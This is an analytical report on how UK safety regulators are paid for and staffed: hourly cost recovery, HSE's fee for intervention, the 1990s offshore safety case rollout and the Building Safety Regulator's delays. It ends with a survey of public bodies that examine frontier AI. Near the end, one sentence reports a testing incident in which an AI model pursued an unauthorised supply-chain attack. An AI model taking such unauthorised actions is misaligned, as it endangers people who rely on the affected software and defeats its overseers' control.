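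For safety cases, combining hourly charges with an annual fee, as the United States does, looks better than any single method. Hourly charges make a company pay for the complexity of its own case, while an annual fee can keep a specialist employed during a quiet year. The annual fee works less well in a new industry, where there may be only a few companies to share it.

Charging small firms remains a problem. One objection in HSE's consultation was that the proposed explosives rate was too high and that administrators' time should cost less than specialists'. HSE uses a single blended rate for each regime. OPRED charges a separate rate of £130 an hour for administrative staff, which is fairer to a company whose application mostly needs processing but requires separate accounts for each group of staff.

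Others told HSE that taxes should pay for this work, or that charges could threaten new technologies such as geothermal energy. HSE replied that it knew of no evidence from its other regimes that charges stifled innovation or investment. This is weak evidence, because a company that gave up on a project before contacting HSE would not appear in its records. Of the 38 respondents, 11 opposed full charges for wind and marine energy, and another 11 supported them or were neutral.

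### Does hourly billing reward long assessments?

A regulator that bills by the hour receives more money if an assessment takes longer, although the assessor gains nothing personally and neither HSE nor ONR may make a profit from its charges. When there are more cases than assessors can handle, spending an extra week on one delays another and brings in no extra income. The temptation to prolong an assessment is greater in a quiet year, when assessors may have no other work to bill for.

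The limited evidence does not suggest that regulators inflate their bills. During the transition to the 2015 offshore regulations, HSE charged less per safety case, on average, than officials had forecast. ONR's spending barely changed between 2024/25 and 2025/26, despite a pay award. But both regulators could still be doing unnecessary work in good faith, and their bills would not reveal it.

Slowness is probably a bigger problem than padding. If an assessment delays a new platform by a month, the company loses a month's production and the regulator still recovers its costs. Fingleton makes the broader point that neither regulators nor operators have incentives to minimise social costs. Deadlines like HSE's 180 days help. Changing how regulators charge might not, since a tax-funded regulator does not pay for the delay either.

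Companies can formally dispute an ONR bill within ten days of the invoice date. ONR's finance director investigates with help from the relevant regulatory director, and a company that is still unhappy can appeal to ONR's senior leadership team, whose decision is final. The procedure can catch an error in the time records, but because ONR is judging its own charges, a company that thinks ONR did too much work would have more reason to trust an outside reviewer.

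### Does paying the regulator buy leniency?

Auditors and credit rating agencies can lose a client by giving it bad news, but HSE cannot, because a duty holder cannot take its safety case to a more lenient regulator. The duty holder has to pay HSE whether or not HSE accepts the case, and a poor case usually costs more because it takes longer to assess. A central team at HSE issues the invoices and chases late payments, so inspectors do not have to ask for money from the companies whose safety they assess.

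Some companies in HSE's consultation had almost the opposite worry, that charges would turn HSE towards raising revenue or lead it to target firms that paid quickly and argued least. HSE answered that it chooses inspections according to risk and that charging has not harmed its relationships in other regimes. HSE is not a neutral judge of this, but the companies were also predicting the effects of a system that had not yet started.

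Charging companies is riskier when a regulator depends on a few of them for its fees. If one company pays a third of the fees, its closure would leave the regulator with staff it could not afford, so the regulator's managers might hesitate to shut that company down. ONR also warns that late payments could cause it significant funding problems, and it is not allowed to build up working capital from its charges. At the end of March 2026 it had £7.8 million in cash, less than an average month's spending, and was owed £19.5 million, mostly by the companies and government bodies it bills.

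Tax funding would remove this pressure, but a minister who wanted new reactors built quickly could then cut the budget of a regulator that delayed them. ONR is fairly well protected from such cuts because it gets little of its income from government, though it depends on government for loans.

### Paying for future work

Full cost recovery funds current training quite well, because ONR's charges cover staff development and the companies it regulates therefore pay to train their future inspectors. Saving is harder, because ONR cannot charge extra this year to build a reserve for computer systems it will need in five years, or for assessors to handle a future surge in applications.

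One of the strategic risks ONR lists is that its income from charges, grants and loans may not be enough to "fully fund ONR's proposed future investments". It judged that this risk had fallen in 2025/26 because the current arrangements allow suitable investment and it can borrow for capital projects. It took out no new loans that year and repaid £1.7 million.

ONR's capital spending, excluding leases, was £0.1 million, down from £1.1 million the year before. Part of the fall came from counting some IT spending as running costs when ONR had budgeted it as capital. One year of such low capital spending is little evidence of whether ONR could pay for a large project.

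ONR's board has received a paper on funding options, and ONR has begun a wider review in response to the 2025 review of nuclear regulation. ONR wants a simpler way of charging that gives it more flexibility to invest, and it is looking for other sources of money.

The review will have to deal with the ban on cross-subsidy. Suppose ONR wants to hire twenty specialists now for reactor designs it expects in three years. The future applicants cannot pay yet, and some may never apply. Existing licensees could pay through higher indirect costs, but they would partly be funding the assessment of their competitors' reactors. A government loan would let ONR hire now and recover the money from applicants later, but ONR would have to repay the loan even if they never applied.

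## Fee for intervention: charging companies found in breach

Most workplaces that HSE inspects have no safety case and pay nothing for a visit that finds no serious problem. But since October 2012, a company that HSE finds in serious breach of health and safety law has had to pay for the time HSE spends on it. The government introduced this charge, called fee for intervention, to move some of the cost of regulation from taxpayers to lawbreakers. Many companies objected, mainly because they thought it would change how inspectors behaved.

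### How the charge works

The fee applies only to a "material breach", which HSE's *What is fee for intervention?* defines as one that an inspector considers serious enough to justify writing to the company formally and requiring action. In the letter, called a notification of contravention, the inspector must name the law they think the company has broken, give reasons, and state that the company owes a fee. HSE then invoices the company for the time its staff have recorded, at an hourly rate that has been £188 since April 2026.

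The invoice covers the whole original visit, including time the inspector spent on things that were in good order. It also covers writing reports, consulting specialists, interviewing workers and helping the company put things right. If an inspector spends five hours at a furniture factory and finds that the extraction system leaves too much wood dust in the air, the invoice covers all five hours.

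| Work | Hours | Charge at £188 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit | 5 | £940 |
| Advice from a ventilation specialist | 4 | £752 |
| Notification and report | 3 | £564 |
| Checking the repair | 2 | £376 |
| **Total** | **14** | **£2,632** |

If the inspector had thought the dust was a minor problem and only given advice, the factory would have paid nothing, even for the visit. According to HSE's *Guidance on the application of Fee for Intervention (FFI)* (2022), HSE has a legal duty to recover its costs from companies in material breach. So an inspector who finds such a breach presumably cannot waive the fee, even if the company was honest about it.

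### Where the fee meets major-hazard sites

Fee for intervention plays only a small part in regulating sites with safety cases. At an upper-tier COMAH site, HSE normally charges the COMAH rate for all its health and safety work, whether or not it finds a breach. If the site's dangerous substances merely support some other main business, the COMAH rate covers only COMAH work. At lower-tier sites, which hold smaller quantities of dangerous substances, HSE charges the COMAH rate for COMAH work and fee for intervention for breaches of other health and safety law.

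For example, an inspector at a lower-tier chemical warehouse might check the spill containment walls around a storage tank, then notice a conveyor belt without a guard. The company pays £218 an hour for the inspector's work on the tank, even if everything is fine. It pays £188 an hour for the inspector's work on the conveyor, but only if the missing guard is a material breach. At most upper-tier sites, it would pay £218 an hour for both.

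HSE does not charge twice for the same work, and the fee does not apply on licensed nuclear sites. Until HSE extended full charging to wind and marine energy, it could recover costs from that industry only through the fee.

### What the fee brings in

The scheme raised about £2.7 million in its first six months, according to *Triennial Review Report* (Temple, 2014), a government-commissioned review of HSE. HSE had invoiced £10.7 million by January 2014, Construction Management reported. *HSE Report Part One* (2022), by Ashfords, a law firm that advises companies on these charges, puts the total recovered by May 2022 at £127.4 million and the yearly income at about £13.6 million.

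Before the scheme began, the government expected it to bring in about £39 million a year by its third year, including some fees from onshore borehole operators. Anyone making such a forecast has to guess how many companies will break the law, how many breaches inspectors will find and how long each will take to deal with. A regulator that had hired staff based on this forecast would have been about £25 million short every year.

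The fee has not always covered the scheme's costs either. British Safety Council's *HSE increases Fee For Intervention (FFI) charges by almost 20 per cent* reported in 2019 that HSE had lost £1.9 million on the scheme the year before. The hourly rate had risen only from £124 to £129 since 2012. HSE raised it to £154 in April 2019, citing the deficits and inflation. If the scheme was bringing in about £15 million a year, a 13 per cent rise would have covered the loss, so the increase also left some room for rising costs. The rate is now 52 per cent higher than in 2012.

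The fees HSE collects go to the Treasury first, and there is a cap on how much HSE gets back. But Temple found that without the fee HSE would be short of about £20 million a year, so HSE had a financial interest in the scheme. According to Ashfords, taxpayer funding of HSE fell from £218.6 million in 2010 to £129.2 million in 2019. Fee income of £15 million would replace about a sixth of the lost funding.

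### The two reviews of 2014

Martin Temple received 75 written responses and spoke to more than 60 people. Few objected to charging in principle. They complained that the fee was in effect a fine without the usual legal safeguards, and that budget cuts gave HSE a reason to seek income. Temple called it a "dangerous model" to link a regulator's funding to its income from "fines". He recommended phasing the fee out unless HSE could break the link or show that the benefits outweighed the harm. He insisted that HSE's budget should not fall as a result, but did not identify another source of money.

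Temple had no substantial evidence that inspectors were behaving differently, but companies told him they were now reluctant to ask for advice or prolong a visit in case it led to a charge.

He also pointed out that a time-based fee can be larger for a lesser fault. An inspector might need only three hours to deal with a machine that obviously lacks a guard, which would cost the company £564 today. If a company has tried hard to control a chemical hazard but not quite succeeded, inspectors and specialists might need twenty hours to settle what more it should do, and it would pay £3,760.

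A second review followed within months. Alan Harding, a professor of public policy, chaired its panel, which included people from a trade union, the Federation of Small Businesses and the government department then responsible for HSE. The panel used HSE's research on how inspectors and companies had behaved before and after the fee, and reanalysed the data. It did no research of its own, as Construction Management noted.

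The panel found that the fee had shifted costs to lawbreakers, that HSE applied it consistently, and that it had not influenced enforcement policy, according to Out-Law's *Health and safety watchdog's 'fee for intervention' scheme has been effective*. The panel saw no viable alternative. It was more cautious about whether the fee made workplaces safer. In its conclusions, reproduced in LRB Consulting's *Fee for Intervention*, it cited only "some evidence" of an incentive to improve. The panel urged HSE never to let fee income affect the size of the inspectorate or its choice of whom to inspect. This advice is difficult to follow because HSE would have to cut its spending if the income disappeared.

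The panel also acknowledged that the scheme had harmed relations between companies and inspectors. According to WorkNest, only 46 per cent of companies inspected under the scheme would ask an inspector for help, and those that had received an invoice were 14 per cent more likely to have a negative opinion of HSE. Without a comparable figure from before 2012, the 46 per cent cannot show how much of the reluctance was due to the fee. The invoiced companies had also been found in breach, so they might have had a negative opinion of HSE even if it had not charged them.

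Violence and aggression towards inspectors almost quadrupled between 2011 and early 2014. Inspectors attributed between a quarter and a third of the incidents to the fee, so even by their estimate more than half of the increase had other causes.

Temple later became HSE's chair. He told the UK Parliament that the fee was controversial when it began but defended the principle of holding lawbreakers to account.

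### Who decides disputes

A company that disagrees with an invoice can query it with HSE for free, and if that fails it can begin a formal dispute. Kennedys' *FFI scheme* explains that, at first, a panel of two HSE managers and one independent person appointed by HSE decided disputes. A company that lost might have to pay for the panel's time as well as the original invoice.

OCS Group, a facilities management company, challenged this appeals process in court, though not the principle of the fee. HSE had sent it a notification in August 2014 about its use of strimmers at Heathrow airport, according to National Law Review, and had rejected its appeal. In 2016 Mr Justice Kerr let the case go ahead, saying it was arguable that HSE was unlawfully acting as "judge in its own cause", according to Temple Garden Chambers' *HSE’s Fee for Intervention Appeals process to be judicially reviewed* (2016).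 HSE settled shortly before the hearing, so the court never ruled whether the process was lawful.

HSE consulted on a new process for disputing fees in spring 2017 and had until 1 September to introduce it, according to Designing Buildings' *Fee for intervention FFI*. Disputes now go to a panel independent of HSE, made up of a lawyer and two people with practical experience of managing health and safety. The company can see what HSE has told the panel and respond to it, but the panel meets the company only in exceptional cases. A company that loses still pays for the panel's work.

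HSE did not make the same change for charges that apply without a breach. According to HSE's *Query or dispute a cost recovery invoice*, three senior HSE officials and one outsider hear disputes about COMAH and offshore invoices. This is easier to defend because the panel decides whether HSE's charges were proper and reasonable, not whether the company broke the law.

Companies queried only 2.8 per cent of the 48,707 invoices that HSE issued for the fee between 2018/19 and 2020/21, according to figures HSE gave Ashfords for its *HSE Report Part Two* (2022). HSE wholly or partly accepted 56 per cent of those queries. Formal disputes were much less successful. Companies wholly or partly won fewer than ten in the two years when the disputes panel sat.

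In 2015 a minister told Parliament that Harding's panel had taken the low number of appeals as a sign of little dissatisfaction, according to StreetGuide's *PARLIAMENTARY WRITTEN QUESTION* (2015). Ashfords instead says that companies that strongly disagree often pay anyway because they fear upsetting HSE or getting a larger bill. Ashfords would gain from more disputes, but its explanation fits the figures at least as well. If companies queried every invoice they thought wrong, it would be surprising for so few companies to submit queries and so many of those queries to succeed.

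### What the evidence can settle

There is a strong case that the fee is fair. If the furniture factory did not pay the £2,632 for the intervention over its dust, taxpayers would, including competitors that bought a proper extraction system. The case that the fee deters breaches is weaker, because it is usually small. Ashfords calculated an average of about £1,373 per intervention in 2021/22, which would not persuade many companies to spend £20,000 on ventilation unless they also feared prosecution.

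Little evidence supports the claim that inspectors invent or exaggerate breaches to raise money. Inspectors do not receive the fees. HSE had most reason to seek more fee income in the late 2010s, when the scheme was losing money, but the number of invoices fell from 20,015 in 2018/19 to 17,641 the following year. HSE made up the shortfall by raising its rate.

The fee could also make inspectors more lenient. An inspector who wants to spare a cooperative company the fee has to treat a borderline breach as needing only advice, and HSE would then have no formal record of it. Such leniency would be as hard to detect as exaggeration, since often nobody else from HSE has seen the workplace.

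There is better evidence that the fee discourages openness. Companies told Temple that it does, and the 46 per cent figure is consistent with this. But this evidence shows only what companies say they would do. A stronger test would compare requests for advice before and after October 2012, in industries that became liable for the fee and in industries such as offshore oil that already paid for regulation. Another test is possible in the wind industry. If the fee made wind operators less open, they should have become more open once HSE stopped charging them the fee. The new hourly charges could also discourage openness, so this comparison would need care.

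### Charging for fault when a regulator relies on candour

A charge that discourages companies from being open does more damage to safety case assessment than to inspection. An inspector can see a missing machine guard without the company's help, but an assessor depends much more on what the company has chosen to write down.

A frontier AI developer might find in its own tests that a safeguard sometimes fails. If it reports this in its safety case, and the regulator spends 50 hours examining the problem and treats it as a breach, the developer would pay £9,400 at HSE's current rate. If it leaves the failure out, it would pay nothing unless somebody found out. The fee hardly matters to a large company, but the letter that comes with it does, because it is an official statement that the developer broke the law, and people suing the developer might later obtain it. The developer's lawyers would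 therefore want to check every admission in the safety case before the regulator saw it.

Assessment would also become more adversarial. Offshore, HSE can raise an assessment issue and ask for better evidence without accusing anyone of an offence. If the regulator could charge for that work only by finding a breach, an ordinary disagreement about whether a further precaution was reasonably practicable would become a legal dispute that an independent panel would need to hear.

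The fee would not pay for the specialists either. An assessor with 981 casework hours a year would bring in about £184,000 at £188 an hour if every hour concerned a breach. If only a quarter did, the income would be £46,000, about 40% of the £116,000 that ONR spends on staff per full-time equivalent.

Hourly charging without a finding of fault solves most of this, but a developer can still pay more for being candid. The 50 hours would cost it £16,600 at HSE's offshore rate, and a vaguer safety case might have avoided them. A regulator could use an annual fee to pay for the first examination of any weakness a company discloses, and charge by the hour for the rest of the assessment. Reporting a problem would then add nothing to the company's bill unless the problem needed a lot more work.

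The regulator would still need a way to punish companies that hide what they know. A court could fine them, and the money could go to the Treasury, with none returned to the regulator. The fine would have to be far larger than what a company could save by keeping quiet, including the cost of delaying a product while the regulator investigated the problem.

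## Staffing a new approval regime from the start

HSE and ONR built their specialist teams over decades. A new regulator has to hire and train assessors while companies wait for decisions, and if the new law covers existing operations, most of the safety cases arrive at once. HSE has faced this twice, with offshore oil and gas in the 1990s and with high-rise buildings in England from 2023. It met its offshore deadline, but its building decisions were months late.

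### The inspectorate before Piper Alpha

In 1988 the Department of Energy regulated offshore safety, mainly by checking installations against detailed rules. Its inspectors visited Piper Alpha in June 1987 and again in June 1988, the month before the explosion. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, called these inspections "superficial to the point of being little use as a test of safety" (Oil and Gas Journal, 1990). The inspectors had missed deficiencies that were easy to find. Cullen blamed this partly on inadequate guidance and "persistent undermanning".

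In Hansard's *North Sea safety*, part of Parliament's official record, an MP claimed that half of the inspectors' posts were vacant at the time of the disaster. The minister did not dispute the figure, but replied that inspectors had received a 23 per cent pay rise and that their authorised posts had grown from 21 in 1977 to 60 in November 1990. Authorised posts include vacancies, however, and Hansard (1990) shows only 44 inspectors in post in March 1990.

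The department also used outside certifying authorities, whose technical staff did about 250 person-years of work annually. That was several times what the department's own inspectors could do, so the total effort was not as small as the vacancies suggest.

Cullen also doubted whether this type of inspection could show how well a company managed safety, so filling the empty posts would not have been enough. He recommended safety cases and a single offshore regulator within HSE with its own specialist inspectors.

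### Building the Offshore Safety Division

HSE's Offshore Safety Division opened in April 1991 with about 100 staff. According to Barrell, its first head, the government promised to raise spending on offshore safety regulation from £13 million in 1990/91 to £35 million in 1994/95, and HSE aimed to have about 400 staff by April 1994.

Hiring was slow even though many people applied. HSE's first advertisement, in March 1991, attracted 533 applicants (Hansard, 1991). Ten months later, HSE had made 39 offers and had 19 recruits at work (Hansard, 1992). Most of the 82 inspectors then in post had come from elsewhere in government, 39 from the Department of Energy and 25 from other parts of HSE (one had since retired). HSE needed another 40 to reach its target of 122 inspectors by April 1992, and had 108 by that date.

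Hansard (1996) gives the division's later staff numbers, in full-time equivalents:

| Date | Staff | Progress with safety cases |
|---|---|---|
| April 1991 | About 100 | Regulations not yet drafted |
| April 1992 | 226 | Consultation on draft regulations |
| April 1993 | 320 | Regulations about to take effect |
| April 1994 | 375 | First wave under assessment |
| April 1995 | 343 | 89 accepted |
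| March 1996 | 309 | First wave complete |

The division did not have 400 staff on any of these dates. Part of the fall in 1995 may reflect a new way of counting part-timers. But HSE had two years and eight months to recruit before the main deadline for submissions, and it more than tripled the division's staff in that time.

### The first 216 safety cases

Companies had to submit a safety case for every existing installation by 30 November 1993. They could keep operating an installation while HSE assessed its case, but from 30 November 1995 they needed HSE's acceptance. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) reports that 216 cases arrived by the first deadline. *Experiences of U.K. safety changes* (Knott, 1993) reports that companies had submitted fewer than a quarter of them ten weeks earlier, so well over 150 arrived in those last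 ten weeks.

HSE had practised on six safety cases that companies volunteered before the law required them. It then agreed with the industry on 61 "exemplars", with at least one from each operator, and assessed those first, as the Oil and Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* (1994) describes. If HSE and an operator disagreed about, say, how to calculate explosion risks, they could settle the question once instead of separately for each platform.

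A case manager led each assessment. Four technical units did much of the specialist work, covering structures, equipment and pipelines, process safety and explosions, and external hazards and evacuation. Brighton, Feamley and Brearley (1995), in *HSE Assessment of Explosion Risk Analysis in Offshore Safety Cases*, write that the deadline put a "strict limitation" on the resources HSE could give each case. Assessors checked the overall argument, then tested selected areas where the risk was high or the approach was new.

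Even selective testing needed expertise. Some designers had estimated explosion pressures with models that ignored small obstructions such as pipes and cable trays. In one example, such a model predicted 0.5 bar, while a more detailed one predicted 3 bar. An assessor who did not know the limits of the simpler model would have had no reason to question its result.

HSE's evaluation does not give the number of people who assessed the cases. If inspectors made up the same share of the division in April 1994 as in April 1992, the division had about 180 inspectors, or one for every 1.2 cases. HSE now has about one offshore specialist for every 2.3 installations. So starting the regime may have taken about twice as many specialists per installation as running it does, though the two figures count somewhat different groups of people.

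HSE had planned to finish 118 assessments by the end of March 1995 but had completed 92. It had accepted 89 cases in the sixteen months since the deadline, fewer than six a month. By 30 November, however, it had accepted 225 cases for existing installations (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Although the division had lost staff, it accepted about 17 cases a month over those eight months, three times the earlier rate.

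In *Nearing The "Sunny Uplands" of Robens' Self Regulation*, Allison (1995), who had taken over from Barrell, attributes the faster progress to HSE's simplified assessment process and guidance, the exemplars, and a regular meeting of senior managers from HSE and the industry. Many cases were probably also well advanced by March and reached a decision at about the same time.

HSE may have become more lenient too. It refused none of the cases, and it accepted many on the basis of promised improvements. But by March 1995 its assessors had sent companies 588 notes about problems that could block acceptance. In a small sample of cases, about 10 per cent of assessors' notes led to changes in equipment or management, and the rest to clarification or further information. One rig owner withdrew its case after HSE challenged it, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. The assessments therefore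 had some practical effect, but nobody has compared the cases HSE accepted early with those it accepted in the final rush.

Accepting promises also moved work into the following years. Baily, who worked at HSE, reports that companies were soon looking for alternatives to some of the improvements they had promised. Inspectors had to assess the arguments for these alternatives while checking that other companies had kept their promises. HSE had also accepted 42 further submissions by the end of May 1996 and was assessing another 31. If the government had cut the division's staff as soon as the first wave ended, fewer people would have been left to do this work.

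The regulator's costs were small next to the industry's. HSE put the cost of complying with the safety case regulations at £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995. Three years of the division's planned peak budget would have come to £105 million, less than a tenth of that.

### The Building Safety Regulator

The Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in London in 2017. Parliament responded by creating the Building Safety Regulator within HSE. In October 2023, the regulator became the building control authority for all "higher-risk buildings" in England, which are mostly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Developers need its approval before they start building (gateway 2) and again before people move in (gateway 3). Owners of occupied blocks must also prepare safety cases, which the regulator assesses.

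A gateway 2 application raises the same staffing problem as a safety case, although it is not one itself. The regulator needs several kinds of specialist to decide whether a particular design meets broad safety requirements. It originally assembled a separate team for each application, typically with a building inspector, a fire specialist and a structural engineer. Many of these specialists worked for local authorities, fire services or private firms, which had their own work to do and were short of the same people. The Building Safety Regulator (2026) still counts people working on applications inside and outside the organisation.

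The law allows 12 weeks for a decision on a new building. Housing Today (2026) reported that in August 2025 the median approval took 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39 per cent of the applications it decided. In December the House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee published *The Building Safety Regulator* (2025), after an inquiry that received 147 written submissions. The committee welcomed the closer scrutiny of building work but called the delays "unacceptable", according to Specification Online's *Building Safety Regulator delays unacceptable says Lords Committee* (2025). Residents were waiting longer for builders to remove dangerous cladding, and leaseholders' costs were rising. The committee also thought the delays put the government's target of 1.5 million new homes by 2029 at risk.

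An approval process meant to make buildings safer was prolonging a known danger in some of them, because landlords could not start replacing cladding until the regulator had approved the work. Companies operating offshore had been able to make improvements while HSE was still reading their safety cases.

The regulator had begun to change before the committee reported. In August 2025 it set up an Innovation Unit to handle applications for new buildings with a more central team of specialists. It also made more use of "approval with requirements", a conditional approval that lets work start before the developer has settled every detail. In January 2026 it left HSE and became a separate body. The latest figures come from the Building Safety Regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026):

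| | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New buildings, median weeks | 43 | 22 | 20 |
| New buildings, approval rate | 39% | 92% | 95% |
| Cladding and other remediation, median weeks | 43 | 33 | 32 |

These are big improvements, although 20 weeks is still well over the legal limit. They began before the regulator left HSE. The overall approval rate had already reached 73 per cent in November 2025, two months before the move, according to the Building Safety Regulator's *Building Control Approval application data* for that month (2025).

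The approval rate leaves out applications that the regulator treats as invalid or that developers withdraw. Between May and August 2026 the regulator made 340 decisions and approved 82 per cent, but another 300 applications were invalid or withdrawn, according to FIS (2026). If those are included, only about 44 per cent of applications ended in approval. Turning away incomplete applications early is sensible, since it saves specialists' time for the rest, but it means that a rising approval rate is weak evidence on its own that applications are getting better.

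Median decision times can also mislead, because they cover only finished cases. At the start of November 2026 the regulator had 183 live applications for new buildings and conversions and had decided 42 in twelve weeks. At that pace the queue would take a year to clear, or about nine months if applications also dropped out as often as they did in the summer. Part of the queue came from developers rushing to apply before a new building levy began on 1 October. They submitted 64 applications in September and six in October.

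Refurbishments make up most of the caseload. The Building Safety Regulator had 1,159 live applications of all kinds in January 2026, according to its *Building control approval application data* (2026). By November it had 1,591 for new buildings, remediation and internal refurbishment alone, of which 1,116 were refurbishments. It had put new buildings first, with remediation as its other priority, so it sped up decisions on towers partly by making people who wanted to refurbish flats wait longer. The committee wanted a simpler process for minor works, and more training of building inspectors and fire engineers.

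No new building that passed gateway 2 has yet reached its final assessment at gateway 3, but developers are building 24,689 of the homes approved so far. The regulator can use their construction schedules to estimate when it will need staff for the gateway 3 assessments.

### Should a thinly staffed regulator use safety cases?

After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, some reformers wanted the United States to adopt safety cases for offshore drilling. Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued against this in *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011). A safety case regime depends on experts who can challenge the company's argument. Without them, the company in effect approves its own safety case, and Steinzor thought American regulators had too few such experts.

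In 2010 about 55 federal inspectors covered some 3,000 oil and gas facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, or one for every 55. HSE now has one specialist for every 2.3 installations. The difference in staffing is large, but these ratios exaggerate it because many of the Gulf facilities were small and had nobody living on them.

When a fire broke out at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, in 2012, the state had only a handful of process safety inspectors for well over a thousand hazardous plants. Investigators at the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, proposed replacing the state's refinery rules with a safety case regime, run by an independent regulator with enough money and technical expertise to make it work. Board members disagreed about the proposal and put off a decision in January 2014.

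Neither proposal for American safety cases went ahead in full. California charged refineries fees to pay for more inspectors and brought in stricter refinery rules in 2017, but refineries there can operate without a regulator accepting a safety case. Federal offshore rules require companies to have a safety management system and get it audited, but they do not require a regulator to accept it, as British rules do for safety cases. So the United States has not tested whether Steinzor or the board was right.

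Steinzor and the board agree that a safety case regime needs expert staff. They disagree about whether a government should adopt the regime before it has those staff, in the hope that they will follow. The experience of HSE's offshore division supports the board's position, since the government did provide the funding after Piper Alpha. The Building Safety Regulator's experience shows that the legal duty can take effect before the regulator has enough specialists.

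A regulator that keeps fixed rules still needs enough inspectors. The UK Department of Energy had detailed rules but too few inspectors, and its inspectors missed obvious faults on Piper Alpha. Checking compliance takes less work than assessing safety cases, so it makes sense to keep fixed rules for well-understood hazards, but not to rely on them for technology that nobody yet knows how to write rules for.

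In its early years the Building Safety Regulator rejected most applications and took far too long over them, whereas Steinzor worried that a weak regulator would approve too much. Whether an understaffed regulator approves too much or delays too long probably depends on who suffers if it does not decide. HSE would have had to shut down working platforms if it had missed its 1995 deadline, so it had a strong reason to accept promises. When the Building Safety Regulator was late, the delay hurt developers and residents.

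### Signs that a regime is short of staff

No single figure shows whether a regulator has enough assessors. These are easy to collect and hard to explain away if several get worse together:

| Sign | What to measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Queues | Live cases divided by cases closed each month | Rejecting applications at the door shortens the queue without assessing anything |
| Repeated extensions | Share of cases extended more than once | Companies may agree to extensions because they have no real choice |
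| Shallow sampling | Hours per topic, and how much of the evidence assessors tested | A familiar design needs less testing |
| Reliance on one expert | Topics that only one person can assess | A contractor may fill the gap, then leave |
| Assessors diverted from inspection | Planned inspections cancelled or postponed | The plan may already have been too small |

Over twelve weeks in the first three months of 2026, the Building Safety Regulator (2026) received 769 applications and closed 610. It would have had to close 26 per cent more to stop its queue growing.

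Diversion of staff is harder to spot because the regulator still looks busy. During the first wave of offshore safety cases, assessment was the top priority in the Offshore Safety Division's work plan. A serious accident can also divert staff. The investigation of the 2012 gas leak at the Elgin platform involved 24 of HSE's offshore inspectors, according to Energy Voice, and HSE also bought 346 days of outside help at about £630 a day. A regulator can probably find the total of around £218,000, but it cannot so easily replace the platform visits that the 24 inspectors would otherwise have made.

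### Choices open to a designer

**Phased deadlines** would keep safety cases from going out of date in the backlog that a single deadline creates. If HSE had taken in nine offshore cases a month for two years, the last platform would not have got a decision any sooner, but its safety case would have been recent when specialists assessed it. The companies with the greatest hazards could go first, along with one exemplar safety case from each of the other companies. Companies with later deadlines would have longer to learn from the early decisions, which is a little unfair to those that go first.

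A regulator can grant transitional approval, which lets existing operations continue for a fixed period once their operators have submitted a safety case. This avoids shutting down an industry because the regulator is slow. It doesn't help new operations, and it leaves an unsafe site running unless inspectors can still stop it. If the regulator accepts promises of improvements at the end of the period, it should list each improvement with a date and set aside inspectors' time to check them.

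HSE took ten months to get 19 recruits into post from 533 applicants, and the recruits then had to learn the job. A regulator that starts advertising jobs when its law takes effect will therefore spend most of its first two years without trained assessors. It should hire at least its senior specialists before it writes the detailed rules, since they will know which requirements would take a lot of time to assess. The government has to pay for this early period. New staff can practise on voluntary trial cases, like the six that HSE used.

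**Limits on scope.** Refurbishments accounted for 54 per cent of the Building Safety Regulator's gateway 2 decisions in the twelve weeks to November 2026. Offshore, HSE replaced regular resubmissions in 2005 with a safety case meant to last an installation's whole life. An official review found that this reduced the number of submissions and let HSE move staff to other work. The risk of narrowing scope is that a small job can still do serious damage, for instance if a plumber cuts a hole in a wall meant to stop fire spreading. A regulator could leave minor work to ordinary inspectors, require them to refer anything that affects a major safety feature, and have its specialists check a sample of the rest.

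## Who examines frontier AI now, with what staff and money

At the end of 2026, several public bodies examine frontier AI models, but developers don't need approval from any of them to release a model. Britain has the largest team but has given it no legal powers. The European Commission has had strong powers since August 2026 and has about forty people to apply them to model safety. The American centre has a small budget, no permanent head and no power to compel anyone. A New York office will start work in January 2027.

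The figures come from scattered sources and vary in age. Those in the table are from Transformer's autumn 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* and the website of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Others are from Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, which reports an official reply to a member of the European Parliament, and from *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

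| Body | Staff | Technical staff | Money | Power over a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250 (August 2025, Transformer) | Over 100 (November 2026, AISI) | About $80 million a year (implied by ABC News, November 2026) | None |
| European AI Office | Over 140 (2026, before August, Pisonero Hernández) | Most of the 40 or so in its safety unit | €46.5 million at its start (Transformer) | Can demand information and access, fine developers and restrict sale |
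| US centre | Not known | Not known | $10 million a year (November 2026, ABC News) | None |
| New York office | Not known | Not known | Not known | Oversees reporting duties from January 2027 |

### Britain has staff but no powers

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had just over 30 researchers in May 2024 and about 90 technical staff in August 2025, and has since passed 100. Its initial funding was £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's. The $80 million a year in the table is about £59 million at the exchange rate Transformer used, or roughly £237,000 for each of 250 staff, compared with £161,000 at ONR. The comparison is rough because AISI also has to pay for computing power and outside research, and because the staff count is a year older than the budget figure.

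AISI needs developers' permission to test models before release. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A bad result might embarrass a developer into delaying a release, but AISI could not require the delay, and no British law would stop the developer from withdrawing access next time. Peter Wallich, a former adviser at AISI, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that evaluations tend to lag behind deployment and that some risks appear only once organisations are using a system.

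Testing can also cause harm. In October 2026 AISI published an investigation of an incident in its own testing, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) that nobody had authorised. HSE's offshore specialists don't endanger a platform by reading its safety case, but an AI regulator that runs dangerous models itself needs security staff to contain them, as well as people to judge the results.

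### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

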